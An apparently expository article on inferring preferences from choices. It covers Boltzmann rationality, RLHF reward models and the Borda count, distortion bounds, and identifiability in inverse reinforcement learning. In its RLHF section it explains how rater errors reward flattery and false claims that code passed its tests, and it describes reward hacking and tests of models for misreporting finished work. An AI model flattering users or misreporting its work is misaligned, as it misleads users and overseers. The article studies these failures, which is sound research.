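If a person's errors are random, more data can overcome them. *Recovering utility* (2023) shows that in many popular models of decision-making, an observer with enough choices can very probably find a utility function close to the true one, even if the person sometimes deviates from their preferences at random. When the person picks A 73% of the time, any single choice has a 27% chance of being an error. But after 100 choices, the estimated utility gap will fall between about 0.6 and 1.4 roughly 95% of the time, and after 10,000 it will fall between about 0.96 and 1.04. The errors even help the observer measure the gap, because if the person always picked A, the observer would learn that A is better but not by how much.

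Systematic errors don't cancel out in this way. Suppose the doughnut buyer buys a doughnut on 90% of evenings and fruit on the other 10%. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so with β equal to 1, the observer infers that a doughnut is worth 2.2 more than fruit. But suppose a doughnut is really worth 1 less than fruit to this person, and the smell from the bakery overwhelms them on most evenings. If their errors followed the Boltzmann rule, they would buy a doughnut on only 27% of evenings.

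The observer's 95% confidence interval is about 1.5 to 2.9 after 100 evenings and about 2.13 to 2.26 after 10,000. The true value is −1, so the extra data has only made the observer more confident in a wrong answer. As long as β is positive, the model always gives the better option a higher probability, so the observer will interpret any mistake that a person makes more than half the time as a preference. Theorists have since studied how much a wrong decision model can distort the inferred rewards.

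Choices that follow a regular pattern can also look random. Lazzati and Metelli describe a choice between a certain €50 and an even chance of €200 or nothing. A person might take the €50 when they have earned nothing so far, but gamble when they already have €100. If they face the choice equally often in each position, an observer whose model leaves out earlier earnings will see them take each option half the time and conclude that they are indifferent, though they have a clear preference every time.

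Some systematic errors fade as a person gains experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality describes an inability to choose the best option, not a process of learning. The paper therefore adds the person's own estimate of the rewards, which may be wrong at first. It assumes that the total error in these estimates grows more slowly than the number of choices, so the average error shrinks towards zero. This assumption might suit someone trying all the bakeries in a new town, but not someone who still buys doughnuts after years of knowing they will regret it the next morning.

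Another approach is to trust some choices less than others. Standard methods use a single β for all of a person's choices, but *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) gives a lower β to choices that are more likely to be biased. Suppose the doughnut buyer also orders food a day ahead just as often, and chooses doughnuts over fruit in only 20% of those orders. The inferred value of a doughnut then depends heavily on which choices the observer trusts.

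| β for evening purchases | β for orders a day ahead | Inferred value of a doughnut compared with fruit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 more |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 less |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.9 more |

When a person's choices are inconsistent, an observer has to decide which ones to trust, and the choices alone don't show which. LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, describes a proposal by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm to use neuroscience for this. They suggest that inconsistent choices may come from habits and other simple learned responses that overrule a person's deliberate evaluation, and that brain research could help predict when this happens. The observer would still have to assume that deliberate evaluation is a better guide to what the person wants.

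### Why β and the scale of utility cannot be told apart

The estimate of 2.2 also depends on setting β to 1. The Boltzmann rule uses only the product of β and utility, so doubling every utility and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. A person who buys doughnuts on 90% of evenings could mildly prefer them to fruit and choose carefully (a utility difference of 1.1 with a β of 2), or strongly prefer them and choose carelessly (a difference of 22 with a β of 0.1).

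The same is true of whole policies, because doubling every reward doubles Q. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis put a prior on β, which lets the calculation go ahead. But the data are informative only about the product of β and the rewards, so the priors determine how to divide it between them.

This makes no difference when predicting one person's choices in similar situations. It also doesn't affect how an assistant ranks gambles on that person's behalf, because the ranking doesn't depend on the scale of utility. But it does matter when an assistant compares people. Suppose one person picks doughnuts over fruit 90% of the time, another does so 73% of the time, and only one doughnut is left. The first person may want it more, or may just choose more carefully.

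To separate the two, the observer needs a known utility gap. Suppose the person often chooses between identical products priced €1 apart, and picks the cheaper one 88% of the time. If €1 counts as one unit of utility, β must be about 2. If β is the same for food, the preference for doughnuts is worth about €1.10. But people may well pay more attention to prices than to what they eat on the way home. If this person's β for food is only 1, the preference is worth €2.20, and they would still buy doughnuts on 90% of evenings.

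## Learning from comparisons to train language models

Chatbot developers apply the Boltzmann rule on a large scale. They ask people which of two answers is better, fit scores to the choices, and train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually pools the choices of many people as if a single person with fixed values had made them. This causes errors that even unlimited data would not remove.

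### From choices to a reward model

A rater reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the answer they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, typically a language model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects these numbers to the choices:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

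This is the Boltzmann rule for two options with β equal to 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

loss = −ln P(the chosen answer beats the rejected one)

If the two answers have equal scores, the loss is about 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. When many people compare the same pair, the average loss is lowest if the predicted probability of each answer being chosen matches the share of people who chose it.

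The chatbot then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually also penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. Another method, direct preference optimisation, trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but relies on the same Bradley–Terry assumption.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that enough data will recover the true scores if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The difficulties arise when people's choices don't follow the model.

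### What the leading laboratories use

Leading laboratories still used comparisons in 2026, alongside written principles. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks that paid workers do to improve its models, and says that the later stages of training aim for behaviour that fits the values in Claude's constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour Anthropic intends, and says that it has a "crucial role" in training. The training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may also include feedback from ordinary users (Anthropic, 2026).

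Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training, along with examples of following instructions and data for reinforcement learning. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes a service that lets customers adapt Gemini with their own pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Neither Google nor Anthropic says in these descriptions how much the comparisons influence the models.

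OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave, as a target for training and testing. OpenAI says that different parts of this behaviour often need different training techniques. The company also asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review how models behaved on questions involving values. Where their preferences differed from the document, OpenAI sometimes changed the text and sometimes left it alone for practical reasons.

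For mathematics and coding, developers can often check answers automatically and reward the correct ones. When quality has several aspects, as in medical reasoning, they can use rubrics, which list the criteria a good answer should meet. *RUBAS* (2026), which applies rubrics to the safety of AI agents, describes them as a structured alternative to preference rewards. Principles and rubrics reduce the need for comparisons, but someone still has to decide what they contain and how to weigh the criteria.

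### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose raters choose answer A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 90% of the time. To match the first two results, the reward model would have to score A 2.2 points above B, and B 2.2 points above C. It would then predict that C beats A only about 1% of the time, and its average loss over the three pairs would be 1.54. Giving all three answers the same score reduces the average loss to 0.69, the lowest possible. The best fit therefore predicts that raters choose each answer 50% of the time in every pair, although they have a clear preference in all three.

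*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes cycles to different features deciding different comparisons. For example, raters might choose the more accurate answer in one comparison and the clearer answer in another. Cycles can also appear when every rater is consistent but their rankings differ, much as the adviser's choices of meeting place formed a cycle because her ranking changed from day to day. A mix of consistent rankings cannot produce a 90% cycle, because such a cycle violates the triangle inequality that Regenwetter and colleagues use (0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7, and the maximum is 1).

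Equal scores are a reasonable summary if none of the three answers is best. But the scores are equal only because each pair appears equally often. If developers ask about A and B ten times as often as about either of the other pairs, the best fit puts A 0.83 points above C. It then predicts that A beats C 70% of the time, although C beats A 90% of the time.

### When a mild majority preference wins

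Comparisons can also mislead when everyone's preferences are consistent. Suppose 90% of raters value A at 1 and B at 0.95, while the other 10% value A at 0 and B at 1. If nobody makes mistakes, A wins 90% of comparisons and scores 2.2 points higher. But B has the higher average value, 0.955 compared with 0.90 for A, because the majority only slightly prefers A while the minority strongly prefers B. The comparisons don't record how strong these preferences are.

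Some mistakes by the raters would help here. If each rater follows the Boltzmann rule with β equal to 1, the majority picks A only 51% of the time, because the two answers are almost equally good to them. The minority picks B 73% of the time. Overall, B wins 51.2% of comparisons and gets the higher score. Once β rises above about 4.4, the raters make so few mistakes that A wins again.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a more realistic example. A company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college and asks its customers which answers they prefer. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which makes the answers slightly better for most customers and much worse for those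 who need the money.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

In the college example, a customer's income affects their choices but is not an input to the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such information hidden context. It can be a rater's identity, the instructions they followed, or a momentary error of judgement. In their theory, the utility of an answer a is u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. The rater picks the answer with the higher utility in that context, and a tie counts as half a win for each answer.

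Bradley–Terry training provably ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other answers in the set. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any score to any answer. It also assumes a small penalty on large scores, so that a best fit always exists.

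Under the Borda count, the ranking of two answers can depend on whether a third is included. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers ABC (best first) and 40% rank them BCA. With only A and B in the data, A wins. With C included, A beats each of the others 60% of the time, while B beats A 40% of the time and C every time. B's average win rate is 70% and A's is 60%, so the reward model scores B higher, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

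Raters who understand this have a reason to lie. If the 60% claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and A ranks first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this incentive makes systems trained on human comparisons vulnerable to manipulation.

The Borda count scores an answer by its position in each person's ranking, so an extreme preference counts for less than its full strength. This hurts the low-income students, but it also prevents a few people with extreme views from dominating the result, so the Borda count does not always give a worse answer than average utility.

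Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify a case in which the Borda count and average utility agree. In each context, every answer's utility differs from its average by a random amount. If these amounts are independent and come from the same distribution for every answer, and arbitrarily small differences between two of them can occur, the reward model ranks answers by average utility. Without assumptions like these, no algorithm can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

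### Errors, limited information and flattery

The same theorem applies to raters' mistakes. As with the doughnut buyer, purely random mistakes don't change the ranking, but mistakes that depend on the answer can.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin toss makes the utility either twice the number or zero, which could represent answers that people find hard to judge. Every option's average utility still equals its number. But option 0.9 only ties with option 0.4 by Borda count, because it loses to most options when its utility is zero. The scores learned by an ordinary reward model closely matched the Borda count.

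Raters' errors can favour one kind of answer, such as a flattering one. Suppose raters pick a flattering answer over an equally useful plain one 73% of the time. The reward model will then give flattery 1 point. If correcting a user's mistake is worth 0.5 points, an answer that flatters the user and leaves the mistake alone will beat a plain answer that corrects it. Limited information can have a similar effect. A rater who can't run a piece of code may prefer an answer with a claim that the code passed every test, and the reward model will then give points for the claim whether or not it is true.

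Reinforcement learning makes such errors more serious because it searches for whatever scores highest. If flattery earns a point on every topic, a model can easily raise its score by adding it. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* describes a continuing problem with reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing its tasks better.

Developers also test finished models for flattery. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had another AI model look for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattery, agreeing too readily and claiming to have finished an unfinished task. Sonnet 5.5 did better than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, on seven of them and about the same on the eighth, evasiveness about sensitive topics. Raters may still reward flattery despite this improvement, since other parts of the training could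 have counteracted it.

### How much average utility can be lost

Even if comparisons can't always identify the best answer on average, the loss might be small. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by dividing the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve by the average utility a training method achieves. The method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take. A distortion of 2 means the method can lose up to half the available utility.

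In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each user follows the Boltzmann rule with the same β but their own utilities. The two answers in each pair are independent draws from a fixed distribution that gives every answer some chance. Gölz and colleagues prove that, if each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

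This holds even with an unlimited number of users. Suppose β is 5 and about 2.5% of users value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one then balance exactly, so every pair splits 50–50. No method can identify the special answer, although its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other.

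This happens because, under the Boltzmann rule, choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. The minority's preference is 100 times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the minority's choices only about 39 times as far from 50–50.

Nash learning from human feedback, a method that Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed, has the best possible guarantee. It looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against every other permitted policy. RLHF can do worse. When nothing limits how far the chatbot may change, the chatbot always gives the answer with the highest Borda count, and RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the expression above.

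| β | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF with no limit on change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

The distortion of RLHF is the worst-case ratio between the highest average utility any policy could achieve and the average utility of the policy RLHF learns. When β, which measures how consistently raters choose the option they prefer, is large, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, twice the lowest that any method can guarantee. These guarantees get weaker as raters become more consistent, because their choices then reveal less about how strongly they feel.

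The bound for RLHF no longer holds when the chatbot must stay close to its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Suppose β is 10, and almost everyone values answer a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1. One user in 5,000 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. If nearly all the comparisons involve c, the reward model ranks a and b mainly by how often each beats c. Out of 10,000 comparisons with c, b wins about 2.5 and a wins about 2.2, so b gets the higher score. If the original chatbot almost never produces c, training selects b over a, although a's average utility is about 500 times higher.

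This example works only if the answers in the comparisons differ greatly from those the chatbot tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open how high RLHF's distortion can be when the two match. But they show that it can be unlimited, even for a fixed β, if the two answers in a pair are not independent draws. Nash learning's distortion stays at the value in the table in all these cases.

The same concern applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices between chatbots. It shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often, so its choice of pairs could affect which chatbot ranks first.

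### Proposed repairs

A model can represent cycles by scoring pairs of answers instead of single answers. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one such model, the General Preference Model, which gives each pair a score that changes sign when the two answers swap places. In the 90% cycle, it can score A against B, B against C, and C against A at 2.2 each, correctly predicting all three results.

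Pair scores still don't determine which answer a chatbot should give. Nash learning would produce A, B and C equally often, because any other mixture loses to at least one of them. But it doesn't solve the problem of the mild majority. If 90% of raters prefer A only slightly and make no mistakes, A wins 90% of comparisons and Nash learning always chooses it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose replacing each answer's single score with a distribution of possible scores. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. When a rater chooses a over b, the loss is

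−ln Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Another version assigns a probability to each of several fixed score levels. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context affects the answer. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also models rewards as distributions, and it proves that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of its approach.

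Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on a public Anthropic dataset. Raters chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward model's input doesn't include which criterion they used. To measure the effect of this omission, the researchers counted how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to get harmful answers from chatbots. They also measured how often each model's scores matched raters' judgments of which answer to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

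| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Score levels, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, both, judged by a low score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method in the last row ranks each answer by the first percentile of its distribution, so an answer does well only if it scores acceptably in nearly every context. This cut the preference for harmful answers by almost half compared with the ordinary model, but lowered helpfulness by two percentage points. A model that used the distributions without this caution did worse than the ordinary one.

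The method also detected the mixture of questions without being given that information. In the version with means and standard deviations, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

A cautious rule of this kind would also choose B over A in the mild-majority case, because B is worth at least 0.95 to everyone and A is worth nothing to some. But the rule would need the right distributions, and the comparisons in that case show only that 90% of people prefer A.

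Asking each person for more than one comparison gives extra information. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a result by Qin and colleagues that separate two-way choices cannot identify the different types of rater in a mixed group, and that rankings of three or more answers are needed. In Gölz and colleagues' example with the special answer, someone who picks it over two different rivals is more likely to belong to the minority who value it highly. A method could use such patterns to find the special answer, but only if the data record which choices came from the same person. Even then, the lower bound on distortion would still apply to RLHF and Nash learning, because both combine everyone's choices into overall win rates before choosing the best answer.

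## Ambiguous rewards and wrong models of the chooser

Even an observer who knew exactly how a person turns values into actions could not always work out the values, because several reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Researchers call this partial identifiability. It is harmless when all of those functions would lead an assistant to the same decisions, but sometimes they lead to opposite ones. A wrong model of how the person chooses makes the problem worse.

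### Reward functions that produce the same behaviour

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is best. A less obvious change is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. It starts from a function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state any number at all. The new reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

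R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the reward may depend on the state where the person ends up, as well as on the starting state and the action.

Suppose the doughnut buyer can either walk straight home or queue at the bakery and leave with a doughnut. Shaping with a potential of −10 for the bakery and 0 for everywhere else has this effect when γ is 0.9:

| Step | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
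|---|---|---|
| Walk straight home | 1 | 1 |
| Join the queue | 0 | −9 |
| Leave with a doughnut | 2 | 12 |
| Total for the bakery route, discounted | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The original function describes someone who doesn't mind queueing and mildly likes doughnuts, while the shaped one describes someone who hates queueing and loves doughnuts. Both people go to the bakery and prefer it to going home by exactly 0.8.

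The potentials cancel on any route. Each state's potential is added to the total when the person arrives and subtracted one step later, discounted by the same amount. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and that is the same for every policy. Random choices following the Boltzmann rule don't help the observer either, because shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in a state by Φ(s), and the rule depends only on the differences between Q-values.

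An assistant can still go wrong by interpreting each reward value in isolation. If a delivery service could bring doughnuts without the queue, the assistant might conclude from the shaped function that a doughnut is worth 12 and pay far too much. The person's walks home provide no evidence of how much they value a doughnut without a queue.

A second change, called S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose the bakery has sold out on 20% of evenings. One person gets a reward of 2 from a visit when there are doughnuts left and −3 when there are none. Another gets 0 when there are doughnuts left and 5 when there are none. A visit is worth 1 on average to both of them, so they visit equally often.

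*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, proves that shaping and redistribution account for all the ambiguity if the person follows the Boltzmann rule and β is known. The same is true of causal entropy maximisation, in which the person maximises their reward plus α times the entropy of their choices at each step. Neither shaping nor redistribution affects how the reward function ranks policies, so an assistant that uses the inferred rewards in the same environment, with the same discount factor, will rank every policy correctly whichever candidate reward function it picks.

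Someone who always chooses perfectly reveals less about their preferences than someone who sometimes makes mistakes. If a person always picks fruit over a doughnut and a pie, the observer learns that they like fruit best, but not whether they prefer the doughnut or the pie. The observer can infer enough about the rewards to find the best policy, but usually not enough to rank the others.

### When the environment changes

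Ng and Russell wanted reward functions because they should carry over to new situations, but new situations are where the ambiguity causes the most harm. If the bakery in the sold-out example starts baking enough doughnuts for everyone, a visit becomes worth 2 to the first person and 0 to the second. If going home is worth 0.5, both people used to visit, but now only the first should. An assistant that has inferred the wrong reward function predicted every earlier visit correctly but will now give bad advice.

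Skalse and Abate give a more extreme example, in which a machine moves around a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves right, up and right, or down and right, each with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. Consider two reward functions that both give nothing for moving straight up or down:

| Move | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
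| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |

Under both functions, trying to go right on the slippery grid earns 1 on average, and trying to go left earns −1 on average. On a dry grid, where the machine always moves straight, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

Potential shaping causes trouble of this kind when the discount factor changes, but not when only the dynamics change, since the potentials then cancel along every path. If γ falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the bakery route is worth 1.6 under the original function in the first table but only 0.6 under the shaped one, which is less than the 1 for going home. A smaller change in γ has the same effect if the potential is large enough in magnitude. With a potential of −100, the reward is −90 for joining the queue and 102 for leaving with a doughnut. The route is still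 worth 1.8 when γ is 0.9, but only 0.78 when γ is 0.89.

Skalse and Abate measure how far apart two reward functions are by removing any differences that come from shaping, redistribution or scale, and then halving the distance between what is left. The result is 0 if the functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. The distance also limits regret, so when it is small, choosing a policy by one function can lose only a small share of the gap between the best and worst policies under the other.

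For all three decision models (perfect choice, the Boltzmann rule and causal entropy maximisation), the reward functions that fit a person's behaviour include some that are at the maximum distance of 1 after any change in the environment's dynamics, however small. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, as long as the person's actions have some effect on what happens next.

Watching the person in several environments can remove some of the ambiguity. In the sold-out example, the observer could wait until a month when the bakery sells out on half the evenings. A visit would then be worth −0.5 on average to the first person and 2.5 to the second, so only the second would keep visiting. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an observer who can choose the environments freely needs only a small number of experiments to recover the reward function as fully as theory allows.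 Their result assumes that the person chooses perfectly and that rewards depend only on the person's state, which rules out any shaping except adding a constant to every reward.

Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch found in 2021 that combining environments also reduces the ambiguity for causal entropy maximisers whose rewards depend on the state and the action. But if rewards may also depend on the next state, no change in the dynamics will let an observer tell the two people in the queue apart. An observer also can't rearrange someone's life at will, so an assistant mostly has to wait for shops to close and prices to change, and assume that the person's tastes stay the same in the meantime.

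### People who don't follow their own plans

These results assume that people discount the future exponentially. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) extends them to other kinds of discounting, including hyperbolic. In its main example, a person can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefits (30). At any point before exercising they can go home instead, which is worth 0 and ends the episode. A reward that is t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value.

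At the start, buying a membership and using it is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the plan looks better than going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home looks better. What they do depends on how they deal with this conflict:

| Type of person | How they choose | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Stick to the plan that looked best at the start | Buy the membership and exercise |
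| Naive | Follow whatever plan looks best now, without expecting to change it | Buy the membership and go home |
| Sophisticated | Allow for what they will do later | Go home without buying |

Under exponential discounting the three types behave identically, because the plan that is best at the start remains best later. Under any other kind of discounting they can behave differently, so an observer who knows that someone discounts hyperbolically still has to work out which type they are.

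Suppose the observer correctly assumes that the person is naive and follows a version of the Boltzmann rule. A second reward function then produces exactly the same behaviour as the first. It gives 1 for buying the membership, −1 for exercising and 0 for the benefits. Under both functions, buying looks better than going home by 1, and exercising looks worse by 1. But the first function describes someone who would benefit greatly from exercise and keeps putting it off, while the second describes someone who likes owning a gym membership.

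An assistant meant to correct for the person's impatience might plan with exponential discounting and γ at 0.9. It should then get the person to the gym if the first function is correct, because exercising is now worth −16 + 27 = 11, but leave them alone if the second is correct. No amount of data about their purchases and absences from this gym can show which function is correct.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. For any reward function, another one exists that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The theorem applies to all three types of person, in any environment where episodes end after a limited number of steps and actions make some difference. The only exception is when γ exactly equals the factor by which the first step of delay reduces a reward, which is one half for the gym-goer.

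### The economists' version

Economists who study dynamic discrete choice independently developed much the same mathematics and face the same ambiguity. They estimate people's preferences from sequences of decisions, such as when to replace a car, and also represent the person's situation as a Markov decision process. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey by Pranjal Rawat and John Rust, explains that both fields often arrive at the same formula for choice probabilities, an exponential rule like Boltzmann's.

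They interpret the randomness differently. In the economists' models, people choose optimally but respond to things the economist can't see, such as a sudden craving or a sore foot. If these influences add to each option's utility and follow the extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve, the person's choices look random and follow the exponential rule. Someone who picks fruit 27% of the time is then making the best choice every time, and an assistant that "corrected" those choices would make that person worse off.

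Economists often resolve the ambiguity by fixing part of the answer in advance. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that the rewards can be recovered if the economist already knows the discount factor, the distribution of the unseen influences, and the reward from one reference action in every state. Economists often set the reference action's reward to zero. This picks out one reward function from each family of shaped ones, but some predictions about new circumstances depend on the assumption that this reward is zero.

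The two fields also tend to use the results differently. Economists often want to predict what people would do under a policy that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and has changed the rate too rarely for economists to learn much from the changes. Gillingham and colleagues estimated drivers' preferences under the existing tax and simulated alternatives. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on petrol could benefit most people, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Such predictions rely on the inferred preferences still holding under new conditions, so it can matter which set of preferences economists choose from those that fit the old data.

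The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of can tolerate more ambiguity in its reward function. Google Maps researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and used it to recommend routes, improving their quality by 16–24%. The recommendations are for the same kinds of journeys as those in the data, on much the same roads, so many of the differences between candidate reward functions would not change the route.

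People act on their beliefs about what will happen, and these can be wrong. If the observer doesn't know what someone believes, that person's beliefs and values are hard to separate. Going to the bakery is worth 0.9 both to someone who is 90% sure of getting a doughnut and values it at 1, and to someone who is 45% sure and values it at 2. Economists have traditionally assumed that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. An observer who wants to infer the beliefs as well needs other evidence, such as people's own estimates of how likely the bakery is to have sold out.

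### How much error each model tolerates

So far the observer has had the right decision model. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask what happens when the model is wrong. Let f be the rule that the observer assumes and g the rule that the person really follows. Each turns a reward function into a policy. If the person's true reward function is R\*, the observer sees the policy g(R\*) and, given enough data, settles on some reward function R̂ that would explain it:

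f(R̂) = g(R\*)

The assumed rule f is robust to g if every R̂ that satisfies this equation is equivalent to R\*. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires the two reward functions to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies identically. Robustness also requires that inference using f would recover a reward function equivalent to R\* if f were correct, and that the person never behaves in a way that is impossible under f.

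| Assumed decision model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Causal entropy maximisation | A wrong α, and some others with no simple description | A wrong α |

The Boltzmann rule does best. An observer who assumes it will identify the best option as long as the person picks that option more often than any other. Suppose someone picks the best of three options 40% of the time, the worst 35% and the middle one 25%. They break the Boltzmann rule by picking the worst option more often than the middle one. The observer will wrongly put the worst option 0.34 above the middle one (with β at 1), but will still identify the best. The condition fails for the doughnut buyer, who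 values fruit more highly but gives in to the smell of the bakery on 90% of evenings.

The inference can also fail when the chooser has no apparent weakness. Suppose a causal entropy maximiser chooses between a café that serves one dish, worth 1, and a food hall with ten dishes worth 0.9 each. With α at 1 and γ at 0.9, they go to the food hall 88% of the time, because choosing among ten dishes adds so much entropy. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule will conclude that the food hall has better food.

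The model of perfect choice tolerates no errors because any deviation from the best policy changes the inferred rewards. None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, even by the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate find the discount factor result surprising because researchers often choose that number somewhat arbitrarily.

### Small errors in the model

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that any error in the assumed discount factor or dynamics, however small, rules out a guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true reward functions is below 0.5. At that distance, the two functions are nearly unrelated. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had presumed that the inferred reward function would still be nearly right if the discount factor and dynamics were only slightly wrong.

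This can happen in the queue example. Suppose the buyer's true discount factor is 0.89 and their rewards are the original ones, so the bakery route is worth 1.78 to them. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 could explain the buyer's choices with a reward of −90 for the queue and about 102 for the doughnut. If the observer later learns the correct discount factor and plans with it, those rewards make the bakery route worth about 0.76, so the observer advises the buyer to go straight home.

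The theorem describes the worst case when any reward function is possible. If the observer knows more about the rewards, a small error may do little harm. In the earlier doughnut case, for example, a perfect chooser's nightly purchases imply that the next day's discomfort c is at most 1.11 times the pleasure p. Lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.89 raises that limit only to 1.12.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can also matter. Skalse and Abate prove that in any decision model where behaviour varies smoothly with rewards, a nearly correct policy does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function. Someone who picks a doughnut over fruit 50.1% of the time has the opposite preference to someone who does so 49.9% of the time, but an observer would need about a million choices to tell them apart with reasonable confidence.

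The measure counts this as a complete failure because it ignores the scale of the rewards. A near-even split may mean that the person barely cares what they eat, in which case the error is harmless. But the Boltzmann rule can't separate scale from β, so the split could also come from someone who cares a great deal and chooses very carelessly. Ruling out reward functions with small numbers doesn't help either, because shaping can make the numbers as large as one likes without affecting any choice.

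Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan reached a more hopeful conclusion. They also showed that small, deliberately chosen biases in behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but they found conditions under which the error in the rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model of the chooser. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* objects that these conditions include a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists, and a technical requirement that may not hold in typical cases. It also objects to measuring error by the plain distance between two lists of rewards, because reward functions that are close by that measure can rank policies in opposite orders.

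According to the same paper, Chan and colleagues ran experiments in 2021 on a range of models from behavioural psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. This suggests that improving a model is worthwhile in practice, even if the theorems rule out a guarantee.

### Hidden information and long-term plans
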